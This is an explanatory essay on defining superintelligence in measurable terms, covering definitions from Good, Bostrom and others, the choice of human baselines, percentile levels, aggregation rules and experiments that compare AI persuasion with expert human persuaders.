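# Defining superintelligence in measurable terms: human baselines, task coverage and capability measures

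## What do definitions of superintelligence say, and what do they leave open?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), does not count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligent because each is superhuman in only one domain.

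Writers usually place superintelligence above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI roughly equal to humans across most cognitive tasks. They differ on which humans AGI should equal, and Genewein and colleagues choose the median person. Mustafa Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), written for Microsoft AI, starts from the common view that AGI matches human performance at all tasks, and places superintelligence far beyond that.

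Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each AI system helps to build a more capable one, which does the same. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described a "seed AI" that designs an improved version of itself, which might then design a still smarter one. He thought that under some conditions, repeating this could quickly produce radical superintelligence. The seed AI could be less capable than humans in most respects but good at coding and AI research.

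Definitions of AGI and superintelligence compare machines with people. The main ones do so in a sentence or less, so their exact wording matters a lot.

### The wording, from 1965 to 2025

Before anyone spoke of superintelligence in this sense, the mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultra-intelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, this requires the machine to beat the best person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin. Good inferred that such a machine could design better machines, since design is one of those activities. His definition includes no method for telling whether a machine far surpasses someone at, for instance, writing history, and doesn't specify whether the historian may use a library.

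*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) kept the best humans as the comparison but relaxed "all" to "practically every". It defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It named three of these fields: social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), posted to a mailing list in August of that year, replaced "much smarter than" with "greatly outperforms". The difference is small but matters, because a system can outperform people through speed alone, without being smarter in any ordinary sense.

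The 1998 paper also excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Bostrom's 2014 definition is broader. An intellect qualifies if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The comparison is now with "humans" rather than "the best human brains", and "domains of interest" replaces fields, without specifying whose interest. Organisations can also qualify. Bostrom imagines a very large body of well-coordinated knowledge workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, and he counts it as a superintelligence if its collective intelligence is high enough. The two texts therefore differ on what sort of thing can qualify, though not on any real case, since no company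 of 2014 came close to that level.

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, starts from a scale of performance within one domain, meaning one class of problems:

- subhuman: worse than most humans;
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others;
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time;
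- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin;
- optimal: nothing could do better.

A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "at least optimal" because of games like tic-tac-toe, which a careful adult already plays perfectly, so no machine can do better. Good's wording, taken literally, would disqualify every possible machine because of this one game.

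Arbital adds a test of a different kind. A superintelligence need not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no human or group of humans should be able to predict the direction of its error. The same goes for plans. Let U be the system's utility function, a numerical statement of what it is trying to achieve, and suppose an observer expects it to follow plan π₀. If the observer can think of a plan π₁ with

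E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁],

that is, a plan with a higher expected value of U, then the observer should doubt the forecast. A superintelligence would have seen π₁ as well, or something better. This gives people a way to argue that a given system falls short: find a systematic mistake that a human can spot and the system cannot. It is much less use for certifying that a system has arrived, because a failed search for mistakes may only show that the searchers missed them.

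The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to a signatory's article in Asia Times. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The call does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context below it describes leading AI companies' goal as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" can mean each person individually or everyone working together, and the second reading sets a much higher standard.

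### Three ways to exceed humans

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which differ in what they are better at. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom had hardware reasons for taking this form seriously. Biological neurons peak at about 200 Hz, while a microprocessor of the time ran at about 2 GHz, ten million times as fast, though clock speed is a loose guide to speed of thought. Whether such a system exceeds humans depends on whether the score takes account of time. On an exam with no time limit, it would get the same mark as the human it resembles, but if everyone had only one minute, it would score far higher than anyone else.

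A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's condition that its overall performance across very general domains must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If at least one person in every 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has at least 700,000 of them alive at once. None of them needs to be cleverer than the cleverest people who have lived on Earth. Comparing one inhabitant with one human may therefore show no gap, because MegaEarth's superiority lies in its inhabitants' combined performance.

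How large the advantage would be is debatable. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, considers the task of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would finish in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel would finish only a bit sooner than one. In the discussion below the summary, a reader disputed the arithmetic of MegaEarth. The reader pointed out that Europe had Newton in 1700 with under 200 million people, while today's far larger number of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. Others replied that later scientists face harder problems because earlier ones solved the easy ones, but on either account headcount is a poor substitute for a measure of output.

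Bostrom defines quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the concept is murky, but says the system's intelligence would be at least as far above that of humans in quality as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes yet function normally in most other respects. All humans may lack other talents in the same way. A quality superintelligence would solve problems that no collection of ordinary people could, much as an office building full of hack writers might never produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

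A quality superintelligence's lead over humans is hard to measure. On a problem that no human can solve, the human score is zero, so "three times better" has no meaning. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence also need not be better or faster at the things humans can already do. On that reading, it could have abilities that no person has and still fail Good's definition, which requires it to surpass people in everything they do.

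Bostrom recognized that the ranking of the three forms of superintelligence depends on how much time they have. Their "direct reach", what each can do as it stands, differs from task to task. Their "indirect reach" is equal, because any of them could eventually build the others. He concludes, oddly, that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if we can eventually create some form of superintelligence.

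### The form that the definitions share

Behind the different wordings there is a common structure. System S is superintelligent if, on the tasks in set T, its score on measure m exceeds that of baseline H by margin d, under conditions C, with the results combined by rule A. In symbols:

A over all t in T of [ m(S, t, C) − m(H, t, C) ] ≥ d

A definition of superintelligence needs six items specified before anyone can apply it to a real system. The task coverage T is the set of tasks on which the AI has to exceed people. The capability measure m is the scale for performance, such as a percentile or the time taken. The baseline H is the person or group the AI is compared with, and the margin d is how far the AI must exceed that baseline. The test conditions C are the tools, time, compute and surrounding software available to the AI and to the people, including how many copies of the AI may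 work at once. The aggregation rule A combines the results into one verdict.

The choice of A alone can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a system leads the baseline by 40 points on nine tasks, trails it by 10 points on a tenth, and needs a margin of 20. It passes if A is the average, which is a lead of 35 points, but fails if A is the worst result, which is −10. If the rule is "nearly all tasks", the result depends on whether nine out of ten counts as nearly all.

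The table lists the values that each definition supplies. "Word only" means that the definition describes the item with only an adverb or a general noun, which people could reasonably interpret in different ways.

| Definition | Tasks (T) | Measure (m) | Baseline (H) | Margin (d) | Conditions (C) | Rule (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Word only: all intellectual activities | Blank | Fixed: every individual human | Word only: "far" | Blank | Fixed: every activity |
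| Bostrom, 1998 | Word only: fields, with three named | Blank | Fixed: the best human brains | Word only: "much" | Blank | Word only: "practically every" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Word only: domains of interest | Blank | Word only: "humans" | Word only: "greatly" | Blank | Word only: "virtually all" |
| Arbital | Word only: all cognitive domains | Blank | Fixed: all humans | Word only: "significant", or none where play is optimal | Blank | Fixed: every domain |
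| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Word only: cognitive tasks | Blank | Word only: "all humans", singly or together | Word only: "significantly" | Blank | Word only: "essentially all" |

The columns for measure and conditions are empty in every row. Without a time limit, a comparison with humans may not distinguish them from a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans with unlimited time could match a superintelligence on any task by first inventing one and then letting it do the work. To avoid counting that as a human achievement, a definition needs a time limit for the humans and a description of the technology they start with.

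### Is a rough term good enough?

Some of the vagueness is deliberate, for decent reasons. Genewein and colleagues ask which tasks, which types of intelligence and which humans are meant, but choose not to go into detail. They picture intelligence as a continuum, measured in theory by the Legg-Hutter score, which averages performance over all computable tasks. If AGI and ASI lie far apart on that continuum, researchers can discuss how AI might get from one to the other without drawing an exact line for either. Bostrom had similar purposes in 2014. He wrote that his argument didn't require a big breakthrough to be near, and examples and analogies are enough for a book about what might follow such a breakthrough.

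Arbital gives another reason why the exact boundary of superintelligence matters little. Many AI alignment problems should appear well before full superintelligence, which is usually sufficient to cause them but rarely necessary. Researchers should therefore name the particular ability that causes each problem.

The argument from the continuum rests on a questionable assumption, though, that systems line up in a single order and the only difficulty is where to draw the line. Genewein and colleagues concede that real systems may have a jagged profile, far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Observers can disagree about whether such a system is above or below the human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint about Bostrom's book. It counts three conceptions of intelligence in the book, among them the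 ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along a single dimension. A reader can accept that machines might one day do most human tasks without accepting that this would move them up a single scale of intelligence.

Some uses of the word require a precise definition. If a forecaster says that superintelligence will arrive by a certain year, there has to be a way to tell whether the forecast was wrong. A regulator enforcing a ban has to decide whether a particular project falls under it, and if a company announces that it has built superintelligence, others need to be able to judge whether its system qualifies. The 2025 statement is a petition and can't fairly be expected to be as precise as a statute, but any law that took up its demand would have to supply the missing details. The need for a definition has also become more pressing. In 2014 Bostrom could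 treat superintelligence as a possibility for some unknown point in the century, while the 2025 signatories describe it as something that leading companies aim to build within a decade.

J. E. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts these uses by what they require of a definition. People who only want a common vocabulary can tolerate vagueness. Forecasters do best with a definition tied to a measurable trend. Those who want an early warning should accept some false alarms. The requirements are strictest when a verdict triggers legal or financial consequences, because independent evaluators must be able to reach it and interested parties must not be able to manipulate it.

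The paper's example is the partnership contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. As Aguilera Briones reconstructs it from public reports, OpenAI at first made the initial determination of whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue until AGI and that an independent panel would verify any declaration. An amendment in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and the remaining payments independent of technological milestones. The companies revised the arrangements around the contested term "AGI" twice in seven years, but they have not explained the latest change, so it would be a stretch to conclude that the definition proved unworkable.

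### How definitions based on outperforming humans score

Aguilera Briones also proposes a way to grade definitions of AGI for this strictest use. There are five criteria, each with a mark of low, partial or high, and the paper does not add the marks up. One of the families it grades defines AGI as matching or exceeding human performance across most cognitive tasks. That family gets the worst marks of the five families of measurable definitions:

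- Testability: partial. Once somebody picks a set of tests, the results are easy to measure, but the definition names no tests, no aggregation rule and no condition for success.
- Breadth: low. The person making the claim can choose the tasks.
- Autonomy: low. There is no indication of whether good answers to prompts are enough.
- Reference class: low. "Human" can mean the median adult, an expert or all of humanity, and the claimant can decide after seeing the results.
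- Stability over time: low. The set of tasks can grow or shrink afterwards.

A definition can rely just as much on comparison with humans and still score well. A rival definition asks an AI to match a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability taken from an established theory of human cognition. It scores high on testability, breadth and reference class because it specifies which people to compare against and fixes the areas in advance. It scores partial on the other two criteria.

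Aguilera Briones shows how this affects the verdict on a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if systems are judged on the sum of selected tasks, but it fails if they must match that same adult across the whole cognitive profile, because the systems tested had severe deficits in areas such as long-term memory storage. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't establish whether newer systems have the same deficits.

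The grades are safer to read as a careful list of gaps than as a measurement. Aguilera Briones wrote the graded definition by combining common formulations, chose the other definitions and assigned every grade, and acknowledges that no second rater has tried the method.

The paper grades no definition of superintelligence, but its rules can be applied to one fairly easily. Good's definition would probably do a little better than the composite. "Any man however clever" sets a comparison class that a claimant cannot quietly lower, and "all the intellectual activities" prevents anyone from submitting only a favourable few. The definition would still do badly on autonomy, which it does not cover. The stability criterion adds a requirement missing from the six-item form, that the values be fixed before the results come in. The paper has no criterion for the margin, since a claim of AGI requires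 only parity. For superintelligence, evaluators who agreed on the tests and on the people to beat would still have to agree on how large a lead is enough.

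## Better than which humans?

Definitions of superintelligence differ on which humans a machine has to beat. Some baselines are fairly easy to beat and others nearly impossible, so a system can beat several and still be far from beating the next.

### One task, six baselines

Suppose someone hides 100 errors in a company's accounts, and every contestant has one working day to find as many as possible. An AI system finds 85. The human scores in the table are made up, but the ranking would probably be similar for any task where both skill and manpower help.

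| Baseline | Errors found | Does the system exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 5 | Yes |
| Median accountant | 45 | Yes |
| Best accountant in the world | 80 | Yes |
| Best score by anyone on each section of the accounts, added up | 90 | No |
| Firm of 200 accountants | 96 | No |
| Humanity with all its tools, including the system | At least 85 | It can't |

Genewein and colleagues use the median adult as their baseline for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a somewhat higher one, a "well-educated adult". Both baselines are low for specialised work. Most adults have never audited a company or read an X-ray, so a system with a beginner's knowledge can beat the median adult at either task.

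People who do the work for a living are harder to beat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AGI*, a short survey of definitions that reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. The survey also quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires AGI to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify whether those humans are the ones who hold the jobs.

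The best person in a field is a higher baseline than the typical professional. Linch (2026) ranks persuaders this way in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Even within persuasion, the best human differs by task. The article's examples of "peak human" ability are Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai for diplomacy, Bill Clinton for political discussions in person and Donald Trump for television appearances and tweets.

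No one is best at everything, so "better than the best human" has two meanings. One baseline is the top human score on each task, and the other is the highest average that any one person achieves across all tasks. Suppose Ana scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in law, while Ben scores 40 and 90. A system that scores 80 in both beats their averages of 65, but it loses to Ana at mathematics and to Ben at law. Good's machine would have to beat both at their specialities. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between their AGI and their ASI.

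An organisation can divide up a task, check its members' work and draw on more knowledge than any one of them has. A system that outperforms any individual researcher may therefore still fall short of the company that built it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to surpass "expert ensembles" under the same constraints, including tests and price caps. However, it allows the best automated systems to stand in for the human experts, so a system could stop counting as superintelligent because a rival AI improved, even if no human had.

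The baseline in the table's last row, humanity with all its tools, includes the system being tested, so no system can exceed it. People could always submit the 85 errors the system found as their own answer, and would probably find a few more by checking its work.

### The percentile levels in "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turns the lower part of this ladder into a scale that rates a system's performance from 1 to 5, with a Level 0 for things that are not AI, such as a calculator. It also labels each system narrow if it does a clearly scoped set of tasks, or general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks.

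| Level | Standard | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from about 1970 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
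| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. To be rated general at a given level, a system must reach that level's stated performance on most cognitive tasks, and it may exceed it on some. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to treating generality as binary. They propose five levels for it as well.

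From Level 2 to Level 4, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction matters a lot for rare skills. A system at the 50th percentile of radiologists is rated only "Competent", although it reads X-rays better than nearly all adults. A percentile also depends on how much skill people need to be counted. A middling tournament chess player ranks near the bottom of professionals but near the top of everyone who knows the rules.

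Comparisons with all adults are easily confused with comparisons with skilled adults. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as having "median human-level" performance on most cognitive tasks, but equate it with Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, which requires the median of *skilled* adults. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with everyone rather than with illustrators, though they call their placements approximate.

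The top level has a different weakness. A percentile is the share of people whom the system beats, so it stops rising once the system has beaten everyone. In the accounts task, where the best accountant finds 80 errors, a system that finds 81 and one that finds all 100 in a minute would both outperform 100% of individual humans and so be at Level 5. Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" would separate the two systems, at least in principle, but Level 5 doesn't require any particular margin. Level 5 is even less demanding for abilities that no human has, because any success would outperform everybody. Morris and colleagues mention communicating with animals as a possible example.

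Human skill varies widely between Level 4 and Level 5. If a million people have a skill, 10,000 of them are above the 99th percentile, including everyone famous for it. A system that outperformed all but one of those 10,000 would still be at Level 4.

Testing a random sample of people cannot show that a system has reached Level 5. If the system beats all n people in the sample, the evaluators can be 95% confident only that no more than about 3/n of the population would beat it. With 100 people that is 3%, which is too high to establish Level 4. The evaluators would need about 300 people for Level 4, and no sample short of the whole population would rule out a single better person. Chess is easier because decades of tournaments have identified the strongest players, but most intellectual work has no comparable contests.

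### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts, not just individuals, on virtually all tasks. They judge a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could achieve, either through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. Including the best member covers tasks that groups do badly, so if one gifted poet writes better than any group, the system has to write better than that poet.

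More concretely, Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural resources of 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, so it gets a year at most. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work. Genewein and colleagues compare such a group to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. They also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

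They fix the date because technology improves human performance, which makes "better than humans" a harder standard over time. A researcher with a search engine and statistical software can do things that no researcher could do in 1950. They also want to stop the human side from winning by building its own superintelligence, and they judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that. The entire field of AI research did not build a superintelligence between 2010 and 2020, which gives their judgment some support, though the field was never coordinated in the way they imagine.

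The fixed date doesn't obviously prevent the experts from inventing lesser tools during their ten years. By the end of 2020, Google DeepMind had a version of AlphaFold that predicted many protein structures very accurately. A group that started on protein structure in 2010 might therefore have built something similar in that time, and a superintelligence would have to beat that rather than people using the laboratory methods of 2010. But AlphaFold's inventors had chips that improved during the decade, and the definition doesn't settle whether the imaginary experts would get them too.

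No one can run this comparison directly. The nearest substitute is to test a system on a problem that a research field worked on for about ten years without solving. If the system solves it in months, that is some evidence, but only for one problem, and research fields work on many at once. The definition is more useful for conveying how high the bar is than for deciding close cases.

Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative that they call "human obsolescence". Let P(S) be the system's performance alone and P(S + H) its performance together with a large group of people. The system is a superintelligence if

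P(S + H) ≈ P(S),

that is, if adding people makes practically no difference. If the system in the accounts task finds 85 errors alone and 98 with a team of accountants, it fails, because the accountants still contribute 13.

This version needs no technology date, and evaluators could measure both sides of the comparison with real people. Genewein and colleagues think it sets a higher bar than the 2010 version, possibly much higher, because people might still add something long after AI had passed every unaided group. They nevertheless keep the 2010 version. One of their worries is that the word "obsolescence" is misleading, since people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile even if they could add no thinking of their own. The test also has a practical problem, because people add nothing to a perfect tic-tac-toe program and may add nothing to a mediocre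 system whose output they can't understand. A small difference between P(S + H) and P(S) is only impressive when P(S) is already very high.

### How researchers put together a human baseline

Measured baselines come from much smaller groups, and headlines rarely mention the decisions that determine who is in them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, says developers should state how many people took the human version of the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report differences between the human test and the AI's, and justify any unusual choice of summary score. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

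*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and all three reports omitted a few. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether "above the human baseline" means above specialists or above people who happened to be available.

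Recruitment has the most obvious effect on the human score. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) hired 424 fact checkers at £15 an hour through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. They needed approval rates of at least 80% on earlier work, and they completed 18 items in 53 minutes on average, or about three minutes each. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the results of scientific experiments, used specialists instead. About 74% had doctorates, and each answered questions in their own area. This makes the human score more credible as an expert score, but it is the score of a panel, since a biologist did not have to answer the physics questions while the AI had to answer everything.

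*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, has one of the more careful human baselines. Its 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as the AI, and the best human attempt is the baseline.

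When there are only two attempts, the "best human attempt" is a lower standard than a world champion's performance. If evaluators draw n people at random from a pool, the best of them ranks, on average, at the n/(n + 1) point of that pool. The better of two is therefore at about the 67th percentile, and it takes 99 people to reach the 99th. *TasteVal*'s pool is exceptional, so its baseline is probably well above the median AI researcher, but it is not the limit of what people can do.

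Studies also differ in which tools they let humans use. *TasteVal* gave humans and AI the same coding assistant, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so that programming speed wouldn't decide the outcome. It did not let the humans use AI to design experiments or interpret results. In the complementarity study, participants could consult the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, so the "human" score is partly a score for people with AI. Morris and colleagues suggest that the tools allowed should depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

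Paying people for accuracy also has some effect on their scores, though perhaps a small one. *ChatBench* (2025), which studies how people answer test questions with a chatbot's help, ran one pilot with accuracy bonuses and one without. Mean accuracy was higher with bonuses in 19 of 27 comparisons. Bonuses can tempt people to look up answers, so the researchers repeatedly made participants promise not to use outside tools.

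Failed attempts are harder to deal with when the baseline is a time. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task AI models can manage without writing out their reasoning, measuring length by how long people take. Its researchers recruited people through their professional networks, collected 733 attempts, and used only the 495 successful ones to set the human times. If three people solve a problem in 10 minutes and two give up after an hour, the recorded time is 10 minutes, even though 40% of the people couldn't do it. Excluding failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical member of the group.

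### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is one of the few skills for which a single research team has tested AI against several human baselines. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to be persuaded.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy positions. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated the position again. The typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders, which included several versions of Claude and ChatGPT as well as Grok and Gemini, were told to persuade by providing information.

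The first group of human persuaders was random people from Prolific. The second was the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The fourth was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions by vote, and the researchers paid them to study the issues. In every group except the random one, the top four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

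| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
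| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over debaters with coaching comes from the second experiment alone, while the other leads come from a pooled analysis. On the separate estimates, coaching reduced the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1. During coaching, debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

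Changing the human group roughly halves the AI's lead, but the AI still wins. The canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour, did no better than laypeople selected through the tournament, which shows that a professional title doesn't reliably predict performance on the test. Canvassers usually work by speaking, and competitive debaters mainly practise persuading judges, so the test didn't quite match either group's training.

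The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made a version of it write messages of about human length at about human speed. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The restricted version tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across both humans and AIs, the number of checkable claims closely tracked persuasiveness, and tracked it better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The AI's advantage therefore looks like the one Bostrom attributed to a speed superintelligence, because the AI can say much more in the same 14 minutes.

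Whether to count speed depends on the purpose of the comparison. Speed should count for a campaign that wants to change minds, because it benefits from a faster chatbot. The tie is the relevant result for someone who wants to know whether AI has found better arguments than people can produce.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, though the stakes were very low.

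The effects on opinion mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect from either the AI or the humans.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' main estimates, none of the 275 human persuaders matched the AI's average of 13.9 points, and the best individual estimate was 9.9. The researchers calculated that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the AI, assuming that ability within each group is normally distributed. They estimated no spread in ability among the elite debaters, so they substituted an average spread from the other data. The result is strong evidence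 about typical members of these groups, but much weaker evidence about whether a rare person somewhere could do better, because a few hundred people reveal little about the extreme end of a distribution. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their experts, as might persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

In terms of the ladder, the AI beat the median adult and the professionals tested, in typed conversation with strangers. The debaters are a reasonable stand-in for the best individuals at this exercise, but not for Linch's peak humans, who include politicians speaking in person. The experiments did not include an organisation. Each person wrote alone and could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign with researchers, tested scripts and several writers on each conversation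 could supply far more claims per minute than one debater, and persuasion seemed to depend on the number of claims per conversation.

Success outside the laboratory also depends on reaching people. Linch thinks current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but probably not outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants who had agreed to take part, whereas most voters and donors can simply close the window.

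## Which tasks count, and how are the results combined?

After evaluators agree on which humans an AI has to beat, they still need a list of tasks and a rule for combining the results into one verdict. Most definitions of superintelligence cover both with a short phrase, such as "virtually all domains of interest".

The phrase matters more because AI systems have uneven, or jagged, capability profiles, so whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on which failures the definition allows. A system that was about equally good at everything would get the same result under any wording.

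### How many failures does each phrase allow?

Good's definition says "all", so a system that wins 999 tasks on a list of 1,000 fails it. The other phrases allow exceptions without specifying how many or which. In ordinary English, "virtually all" suggests that the exceptions are few, while "essentially all", the wording beside the *Statement on Superintelligence*, suggests that they don't matter. Suppose the one task the system loses is AI research. The system passes under "virtually all", because one loss in 1,000 is few. It fails under "essentially all" if AI research is essential, and people who worry about recursive self-improvement would probably call it the most important item on the list. The drafters may not have intended such a fine difference, but anyone applying their words would have to decide whether this system passes.

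Bostrom's 2014 definition requires a superintelligent system to outperform humans only in "domains of interest", and only in virtually all of those. Some restriction on tasks is necessary, because a list of every conceivable task would include reciting the telephone directory backwards. But people's interests differ. A drug company cares about chemistry and not about sonnets, so a system that writes bad poetry could be superintelligent for the company and not for a publisher. Genewein and colleagues instead write "human interest and activity", which makes clear that humanity's interests count and includes things people do without finding them interesting, such as filing tax returns.

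### Does "cognitive" include the body, experience and social standing?

Many jobs mix cognitive and physical work, so limiting the list to cognitive tasks leaves it unclear whether they count. A surgeon, for example, has to decide where to cut and also make the cut. A system could make better decisions than any surgeon without being able to hold a scalpel, so evaluators have to choose whether to test surgery as a whole or only surgical judgement.

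*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues drop six, mostly physical or sensory ones such as smell, touch and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues made this choice deliberately because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

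*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory and makes the opposite choice. Its generality score is

G = 0.5 × (average score on cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score).

The cognitive domains are quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system that gets full marks in all four but cannot sense or move scores 50%. Under the other scheme, lacking a body does not lower its score.

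Whether to count physical tasks depends on what the term "superintelligence" is used for. Anyone asking whether people will still have paid work must count them, and Hendrycks and colleagues include them in a separate category, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labour economically obsolete. Physical tasks matter less to someone asking whether an AI could out-plan a government, since an AI without a body could pay people to act for it.

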